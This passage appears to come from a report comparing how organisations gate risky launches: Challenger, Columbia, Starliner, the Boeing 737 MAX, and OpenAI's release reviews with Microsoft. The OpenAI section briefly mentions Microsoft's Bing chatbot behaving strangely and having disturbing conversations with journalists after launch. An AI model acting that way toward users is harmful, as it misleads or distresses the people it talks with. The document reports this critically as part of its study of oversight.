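Managers at the next level up did not hear about the argument. Reinartz's deputy had advised him that afternoon to alert Arnold Aldrich, the Level II programme manager, but Reinartz chose not to. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 pm, but to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas. Mulloy said afterwards that the O-rings were a Level III issue that had been resolved at that level without breaking any launch rule. At 5 am the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been settled. Lucas was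 outside the launch chain and did not pass this on. Aldrich, the Level I chief Jesse Moore and the launch director Gene Thomas all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and Thomas said he would not have launched if he had.

Challenger lifted off two hours late, when the air had warmed to 36°F, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Officials at the top two levels of the review had approved the launch based on a favourable recommendation from the levels below, and they had no data of their own to question it.

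### A knowing gamble, or a risk that had come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch resulted from what she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the obvious explanation that managers knew the launch was dangerous and put the schedule ahead of the crew. The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. When it did, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made slightly worse damage look acceptable too. Nobody had to break a rule, because NASA's procedures for accepting risk turned each exception into a precedent.

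Much of the testimony fits her account. Mulloy had the authority to waive the launch constraint and used it openly within his project. The Commission found that managers at Thiokol and at Level III believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded seals. Even Boisjoly presented a chart that evening to explain why Thiokol had been comfortable flying in normal conditions. Hardy promised to respect a refusal from the contractor, which he is unlikely to have done if he cared only about launching.

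The reversed burden of proof is harder for Vaughan to explain, since Lund and Boisjoly both remembered it as a break with normal practice. She argues that Marshall's managers always demanded numbers from anyone who challenged an accepted engineering position, and this time the challengers were the people who wanted to stop the launch. That explains Mulloy's and Hardy's behavior fairly well, but it is less convincing for Thiokol's managers, who had a clear recommendation from their own engineers and set it aside within half an hour of hearing that the customer disliked it.

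The most likely explanation is that years of tolerated damage made the danger look small, and pressure from the schedule and the customer then swayed a decision that managers thought was close. There is little direct evidence that anyone knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. But most of the evidence about what managers believed comes from their own testimony after seven people had died, and few would have admitted to such a gamble.

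The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers knowingly trade safety for schedule, the organisation can give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. If they have come to see a fault as normal, a new decision-maker who reads the same files may well agree with them, so somebody also has to compare each exception with the original limit instead of with the last exception. An AI lab could come to see faults as normal in the same way if it treats every release without an accident as proof that its latest exception was safe.

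### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come loose on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which NASA had images, although the design rules did not allow it. Managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers tried three times to obtain images that could have proved the wing was damaged. They were required to prove the damage first, and managers never secured any images.

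The Board saw the same pattern as in 1986. Its report is often cited in support of Vaughan, but the support is only partly independent because she worked on the chapter that compares the two accidents.

The Board also examined why NASA's safety staff had made so little difference. They attended the meetings but were largely passive. The shuttle programme paid for most of their work, and some safety managers also held positions in the programme they were supposed to check. The safety staff could not do their own detailed analyses, so a safety officer who doubted a decision had to win an argument in committee against people with more data and more engineers. The Board thought that under this arrangement cost and schedule could influence safety judgements without anyone intending it.

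The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would be responsible for technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a vehicle was ready to launch. These powers closely address the failures of 1986, when Mulloy waived a launch constraint he had imposed himself and his own project decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly.

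NASA adopted the idea in a weaker form. In 2003 it set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to carry out independent tests and analyses. In 2005 it made the chief engineer the technical authority, working through experts who each controlled the standards in one field. In 2006 Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, moved much of this authority to the agency's field centres. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, funded from outside the programmes they check. When one of them disagrees with a programme manager, the dispute can go up both chains of command as far as the administrator, who can overrule the technical authority.

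In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery flew safely that July. The reform did not prevent the override, but the objection reached the person who made the decision. In 1986 nobody had taken the objections to Moore.

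### Starliner comes home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last as little as eight days. Five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed on the approach. Four recovered and the capsule docked, but NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts could safely go home in it.

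NASA planned to bring the astronauts home on Starliner. SpaceNews, a trade publication, reports that until late July NASA gave no public sign of considering an alternative, and Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, was still saying he was very confident in the vehicle. Ground tests then reproduced the loss of thrust and revealed that a Teflon seal had swollen in the heat and was restricting propellant flow. Engineers could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down. On 14 August officials said publicly that they had no consensus.

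NASA took the decision in stages. NASA described a programme control board followed by a readiness review at which agency leaders would settle the plan. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, chaired that review, and NASA (2024) said beforehand that it was the place for people to present formal dissents. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024), Bowersox named the following organisations and officials as having been polled on 24 August:

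- the NASA Engineering and Safety Center
- the technical authorities for engineering, safety, and crew health
- the directorate that runs flight operations
- the Commercial Crew Program, which manages Starliner, and the space station programme
- the headquarters director responsible for the station
- the directors of four field centres

All of them favoured bringing Starliner back empty. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, told SpacePolicyOnline that he had expected more disagreement.

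People had voiced their doubts for weeks before the unanimous vote to return Starliner without its crew, so the vote probably reflects a real change of view. Steve Stich, the head of the Commercial Crew Program, said "the teams were very split" at the last technical meeting with Boeing, according to Inverse. Bowersox said he had thought until the final week that the crew might be able to return on Starliner.

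Boeing took part in the review. Bowersox said the company believed in its vehicle and was willing to support a return with or without the crew. NASA chose to return it empty, and no Boeing representative appeared at the briefing announcing the decision. Michigan Public (2024), a radio network, published part of an email in which Nappi told his staff that it was "not the decision we had hoped for" but that they would carry it out. Boeing's approval was not enough for NASA to fly the crew, whereas in 1986 the contractor's managers reversed their company's refusal to approve the launch after NASA objected.

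The burden of proof had also changed since 1986, when objections from Thiokol's engineers did not stop the Challenger launch. NASA explained that the uncertainty about Starliner and the "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Disagreement among the experts was itself a reason not to put the crew on board.

Starliner landed safely in September, but one safe landing is weak evidence that the vehicle was safe for a crew. A thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, and the failure of one more would have killed a crew, according to *We failed them*, The Space Review's account of NASA's later investigation. Stich told reporters after the landing that he still thought the decision to return Starliner uncrewed was right, The Space Review reported.

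Decision structure is only one possible reason NASA returned Starliner without its crew. NASA could bring the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule, and they were safe on the station in the meantime. Officials had eleven weeks to study the thrusters, while Thiokol's engineers had one evening before the Challenger launch. NASA's officials also remembered the shuttle accidents. Bill Nelson, the administrator, had flown on the shuttle mission just before Challenger's last, and Bowersox was living on the space station when Columbia was lost. Having an alternative can't be the whole explanation, though, because NASA could also have waited in 1986. Thiokol initially suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon.

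### What the investigators found in 2026

NASA commissioned an independent investigation of the flight in February 2025 and published the report a year later. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, whose accounts were much less reassuring than the unanimous vote. Some felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others described yelling in meetings. The investigators found that forceful people at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program presented data so optimistically that colleagues took it for lobbying, which discouraged dissent. One interviewee compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return.

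It was also unclear for weeks who was responsible for the decision. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, blamed this on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a serious close call soon after docking. A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Without one, according to the news report *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, many staff believed their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. The space journalist Foust reported that Jared Isaacman, who became NASA administrator in December 2025, said concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare a mishap. Isaacman has now classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category.

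The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's earlier, less critical *Annual Report 2024* (2025) described open retaliation against anyone who raised a safety concern as "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA. That may well be true, but the interviews suggest that people can find dissent exhausting even when nobody punishes it.

The investigators found that the trouble began long before the flight. They concluded that NASA's hands-off approach to the contract had left it knowing too little about the vehicle, and that weak systems engineering at Boeing had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. They also found that the programme had accepted more risk because it wanted two working suppliers. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, adds that officials' fear of Boeing leaving the programme influenced their decisions. Because the launch date kept slipping, the programme spent 41 months of the five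 years before the flight within six months of a planned launch.

Isaacman has some reasons to be hard on his predecessors. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that he has flown twice on SpaceX's rival capsule and wants NASA to rely less on outside engineers. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, and Boeing did not dispute the findings in its public reply, saying it had already made technical and cultural changes in line with them. As of June 2026, the next, uncrewed Starliner flight could still have been up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

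The investigation also makes it harder to credit NASA's structure alone for the 2024 decision. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk and launched the crew without resolving the overheating. NASA had the same technical authorities when it launched the crew in June as when it decided in August not to bring them home on Starliner. By August, five thrusters had failed with people on board, and NASA had another way to get them home.

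NASA's history does support the narrower claim that decision structure affects whether objections reach the people who decide. In 1986 a required approval gave no protection because lower-level managers could resolve an objection without passing it up. In 2006 and 2024 reviewers from outside the programme had a place to take their objections, and the decision-makers heard them. Whether the decision-makers acted on those objections depended on who they were and what alternatives they had. A few decisions by one public agency can't show how often independent reviewers change the outcome, and the officials weighing Starliner's return didn't have to worry that a competitor would release a less careful version first.

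## Boeing: the 737 MAX and engineers who reported to the product division

Boeing faced a competitor when it developed the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. The fullest public account of how Boeing made its decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records, which are harder to dismiss than the committee's conclusions.

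### A division racing Airbus

The 737 MAX programme was part of Boeing Commercial Airplanes, one of the company's three business units, alongside defence and services. Keith Leverkuhn was the programme's general manager. Michael Teal was both its chief project engineer and its deputy programme manager, so he signed off the main design decisions while sharing responsibility for delivering the aircraft on time. Programme leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money. After the first flight in 2016, it gave Teal company stock, partly to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

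Teal told the House committee's staff that no engineers reported to him directly. He directed their daily work, but they reported through the heads of specialist teams, such as structures or propulsion, to Boeing's engineering leaders. As he put it, all of the engineers worked for him and yet none of them did. The committee thought this arrangement weakened accountability because Teal approved designs on the advice of people he did not supervise.

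The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets certain manufacturers approve parts of their own designs. At Boeing it relied on "authorised representatives", employees who checked the company's work against the agency's rules on the FAA's behalf. Beth Pasztor, the executive in charge of their unit, was also the commercial division's vice-president for safety, security and compliance. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 90 per cent of the representatives who replied felt comfortable raising undue pressure with their managers, but 39 per cent had experienced such pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

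The programme began as a hurried response to the A320neo, which Airbus launched in December 2010 with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Within months Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

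### MCAS and the price of simulator training

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

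Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. Teal called this a design objective. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

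Any new feature that pilots had to learn about put that money at risk. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", according to the minutes. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and to keep using the name MCAS internally. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. The same year, an engineer asked for a feature that Boeing's 787 already had, a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

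### Where the engineers' questions stopped

From 2012 to 2016, Boeing's engineers repeatedly considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In November 2012, the company tested this in a simulator. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic, a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people and destroy the aircraft. An engineer therefore asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, assuming some pilots would react slowly, or only as hazardous, assuming training would make them quick enough.

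Boeing chose the lower rating, which did not require a second sensor. That choice relied on pilots recognising the fault quickly, although most of them had not heard of MCAS before the first crash. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the ten-second result, and at least four authorised representatives worked on them or received copies. The House committee found no sign that any of the four told the FAA. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had not known about the result.

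In December 2015 an engineer who was also an authorised representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing did not change the design. Three months later, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a more powerful MCAS that could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if it tested a model, trained it further and released it based on the old results.

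Teal later confirmed that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed knew nothing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The question of MCAS's reliance on a single sensor came up for the last time in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a test pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. The representative who had raised it before now asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. On 22 June, participants in a review meeting decided that other systems would react to a faulty reading and that MCAS needed no redesign to handle one. According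 to the minutes, they also found "no real requirement violation" in the behaviour the test pilot had reported and ruled out further flight tests. The representative did not take the matter to the FAA.

The sensor question therefore ended in a meeting of engineers and pilots, apparently without reaching Teal. There is no evidence that a manager ordered anyone to drop it, whereas Thiokol's managers set aside their engineers' advice before Challenger's launch. Boeing told the committee that its experts had judged that crews could handle repeated activations with well-understood techniques, and the experts may have sincerely believed this. But nobody outside the programme had to agree, and the person with doubts had to show that the design needed changing.

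Raising a concern with a senior manager did not guarantee a better result. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to the aircraft's general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. When they met five weeks later, Pierson told him that the military would pause production over problems like these. According to Pierson's testimony, the manager answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production after the meeting.

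On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The official Indonesian accident report criticised the reliance on one sensor, which made the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure. In simulator tests, its investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a response from the pilot. The airline's practices also mattered. The day before, a crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft when an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised what to do, but the captain left the remedy out of the maintenance log.

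Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's interim accident report also describes a faulty sensor reading followed by four activations of MCAS.

### What the regulator missed

The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated both approvals to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before certifying the aircraft in March 2017. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. An international team of regulators later found that disconnected groups had received information about the system in fragments, which made its implications hard to see. Boeing says it told the FAA about MCAS many times and that agency staff observed the expanded version in flight. That is compatible with the team's finding, because staff could have known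 about MCAS without knowing how it could fail.

The authorised representatives did not close this gap. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. A representative agreed to let Boeing postpone the repair until 2020, and by the time of the Lion Air crash Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The House committee notes that not every such failure to report broke the FAA's rules. The agency's draft review of MCAS after the first crash found no violations.

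The FAA did not have to meet Boeing's sales targets, but it was not cautious enough either. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so.

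### The remedy of 2019 and the review of 2024

In 2019 Boeing's board moved engineers' reporting lines to the company's chief engineer and created a board committee on safety. Pasztor took charge of a new product and services safety organisation that autumn. Boeing also agreed to change MCAS to use both sensors and no longer activate repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots.

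The new reporting lines let a worried engineer raise concerns outside the aircraft programme, but they might not have changed the decision made at the June 2016 meeting. The people there largely agreed with each other, so they had no dispute to escalate. A chief engineer could have caught the mistake only by having someone examine MCAS independently or by requiring a new failure analysis after the redesign.

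Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety processes in 2020, and the FAA published the results in February 2024 as the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel of experts from government, industry and academia read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews at six Boeing sites. By then, Boeing's dedicated safety staff reported to a chief aerospace safety office in central engineering, outside the business units. The approvers who act for the FAA were split between central engineering and the commercial division.

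The panel concluded that the restructured approval unit gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with approvers or retaliate against them. Managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Koenig (2024) of the Associated Press highlighted the panel's finding of a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. The panel also found that procedures were so complex and changed so often that they confused staff. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps since 2019 but had more to do, according to the news story *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report*.

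These findings suggest that the reform helped somewhat, but they can't show how much, because nobody ran the same interviews before 2019. In its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. A year later it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, the FAA said, a Boeing employee had pressed an approver to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the approver had found that it did not meet the standards.

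### Was the division the cause?

Boeing's losses only partly fit the theory of the divisional firm. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. If simulator training would have prevented them, paying Southwest's discount would have made sense if the chance of such a disaster was above about 2 per cent. That calculation leaves out other customers, who might also have wanted discounts or bought from Airbus. Even so, much of the loss fell on the commercial division, so a division head who saw the danger clearly had good reason to act. More likely, the programme's goals made the danger look smaller than it was. Teal and Leverkuhn had also both left their MAX posts before the first crash, so the losses came under their successors.

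Competition from Airbus explains why Boeing chose an old airframe and a tight schedule, but not why MCAS used one sensor when the aircraft already carried two. Airbus faced the same competitive pressure and also has product divisions, yet its A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes in its early years. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies started from different airframes with different engineering problems.

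Many current and former employees blame leadership. They told the House committee that executives put costs and schedules ahead of engineering after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came to Boeing from McDonnell Douglas, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". From 2013 to 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares. Such priorities would help explain why divisional targets mattered so much, but employees' memories of a better past are weak evidence of how Boeing would have handled MCAS before the merger.

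Boeing's military business provides the best evidence against blaming the divisional structure. The company had already put a version of MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker it built for the US Air Force. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. Boeing built this safer system while organised into product divisions. The tanker had a different customer, and no known contract tied its price to whether pilots needed simulator training.

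Weak regulation probably mattered at least as much as the divisional structure, since a regulator that examined MCAS closely could have stopped the design regardless of Boeing's reporting lines. But their effects are hard to separate, because the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. The divisional structure made it easy for a small group to settle the sensor question among themselves, and delegated approval removed the outside reviewer most likely to reopen it.

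## OpenAI, 2022 to 2025: the joint safety board, GPT-4o and a withdrawn update

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also shared its safety reviews with an outside organisation, Microsoft. But Microsoft had a large stake in the result, because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. Unusually, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, a co-founder who had no controlling stake to protect him.

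Much of the evidence about these years comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder who later started a rival lab, filed against OpenAI in 2024 over its shift from charity towards profit. Several former executives and directors testified under oath at the trial in 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Safety reviews were a side issue in the case, so the verdict is weak evidence of who was right about them.

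### A joint board and a test in India

The Deployment Safety Board, run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Microsoft said in October 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. It is unclear whether either company could block a model that the other wanted to release. The reviews were probably rough at first. Helen Toner, who was a director of OpenAI in that period, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

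In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some of his colleagues believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he was told that Microsoft had not waited for the joint safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

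Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. There was some basis for confusion, because Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Later press reports said that Microsoft had withdrawn its denial and confirmed that some of the tests used an early GPT-4. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for more advanced AI, also testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

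The missed review is therefore fairly well established. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing afterwards is less well supported, since he was not on the board and no member has publicly confirmed his account. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful.

OpenAI warned Microsoft about giving Bing a chatbot based on the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023, and within days it was having disturbing conversations with journalists. Semafor found that early testers had already complained about similar behaviour.

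The trial in India had produced warnings, so a missing test doesn't explain this outcome well. Competition probably contributed, since Microsoft wanted to challenge Google in search. But decision structure explains why the warnings had so little effect. Microsoft owned the product, chose the launch date and already had the model, so OpenAI's objections were only advice. In practice, the arrangement worked like a divisional structure with another company as the product unit.

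### What Altman said about approvals

The non-profit board relied largely on Altman to tell it what the separate joint safety board had decided. In the winter of 2022, he told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. Both claims appear in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts.

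A second dispute concerned a later model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he had told her the truth, she answered no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, whose account didn't match Altman's, and she sent the model through the board to be safe (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

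According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati testified that the review took place, which contradicts the lawyer's claim if she was describing the same model. She did not indicate that it delayed the release.

Two members of OpenAI's new board defended Altman's general honesty in May 2024, after Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, criticised the company in The Economist. They said they had found him "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). Both had joined after the disputed events, so their experience doesn't establish what he told Murati or the old board. Altman may honestly have misremembered which enhancements had passed, or misunderstood something a lawyer said about the scope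 of the rules. But several former colleagues described a wider pattern, which makes two unrelated misunderstandings less likely.

Whatever Altman intended, these accounts show a risk that Sah and Stiglitz's voting models leave out, because the models assume that every project reaches its reviewers. At OpenAI, someone first had to decide whether a model needed a review, and a mistake could have led to its release without any reviewer making a decision. Murati prevented that by checking with Kwon. A lab can remove much of this risk by making review the default and allowing only the reviewers to grant exemptions, in writing.

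### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's directors also had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. The new directors answered in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable argument that the launch added little danger, but the old board had no chance to consider it before the release.

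Concerns about Altman led to his dismissal a year later. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Murati had supplied some of the material. On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

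Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would leave otherwise. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff to work under Altman. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. McCauley testified that a planned sale of employees' shares was also at stake. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, as Courthouse News reported.

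Toner blamed Murati for not defending a decision her own evidence had helped bring about, saying "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about its reasons. Both criticisms are plausible. The board had given employees a one-line explanation to weigh against their jobs, their shares and a chief executive most of them supported.

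The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed the staff, Microsoft and a willing successor for the dismissal to last. Stopping a single release would have needed much less support. Few people would resign over a three-week delay, and the directors could have given a specific reason, such as a failed test. But they would have had to know about the release in time, and they often did not. McCauley told the court that the board did not trust the information it received enough to make informed decisions. As far as is publicly known, the board never tried to stop a particular model. It used its strongest power without having made effective use of a lesser one, whereas the Swiss regulator FINMA had used its lesser powers over Credit Suisse but never its strongest.

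The crisis did not begin with a dispute over a release, which makes it weaker evidence about release gates. Toner attributed it to a pattern of behaviour rather than any one action. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Zilis was troubled that the public never learned the firm's detailed findings. But the disputed safety approvals contributed to the loss of trust, so safety and trust are harder to separate as causes than WilmerHale's conclusion suggests.

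Altman's return is also good evidence for calling OpenAI founder-centric. Anyone thinking of overruling him after November 2023 knew how the last attempt had ended, and McCauley warned the court about a company where "it all comes down to one CEO making those decisions". Yet Murati complained that he avoided controversial decisions, delayed others and told people what they wanted to hear. She had also sent a model to review after he said it didn't need one. A founder who dislikes conflict may leave colleagues with different ideas of what he has approved, which is a different danger from a founder who overrides everybody.

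### Leadership decides, and the board may reverse

In December 2023, a month after the crisis, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which covered four kinds of severe risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. Staff would score each model from low to critical before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with the safeguards.

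The framework also created a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company to review the test reports and send them to the leadership and the board at the same time. Leadership "is the decision-maker" and the board "holds the right to reverse decisions" (quoted in ETV Bharat). OpenAI has since revised the framework, and its board now has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025).

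Sending reports directly to the board was a sensible response to the earlier failures, because directors no longer had to rely on Altman's summary. Previously, a director who doubted that summary had to investigate it, as Toner did with the three enhancements.

A right to reverse a release is still weaker than a required approval, because the release would go ahead if the directors were busy or received a report the night before launch. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the leadership and the board would each approve 0.3 of unsafe models. If the board had to approve every release, only 0.09 of unsafe models would pass. If it examined only one release in five and let the others through, the figure would be 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.26, barely better than the 0.3 that would pass if the leadership decided alone. The board could stop even fewer if the directors expected a reversal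 to provoke another revolt.

Employees also had reason to hesitate before warning the board informally. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, gave the directors a memo about weak security after a serious incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for it and, when it dismissed him in 2024, told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. The blogger thezvi relayed this account in *OpenAI #8* and stressed that it was only one side of the story. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

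### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, was the first major new model to which it applied the framework. The model could handle speech and images as well as text, and it was to power ChatGPT. Two months later, the Washington Post published an account of the testing, based on three people familiar with the tests and a member of the preparedness team, which ran them.

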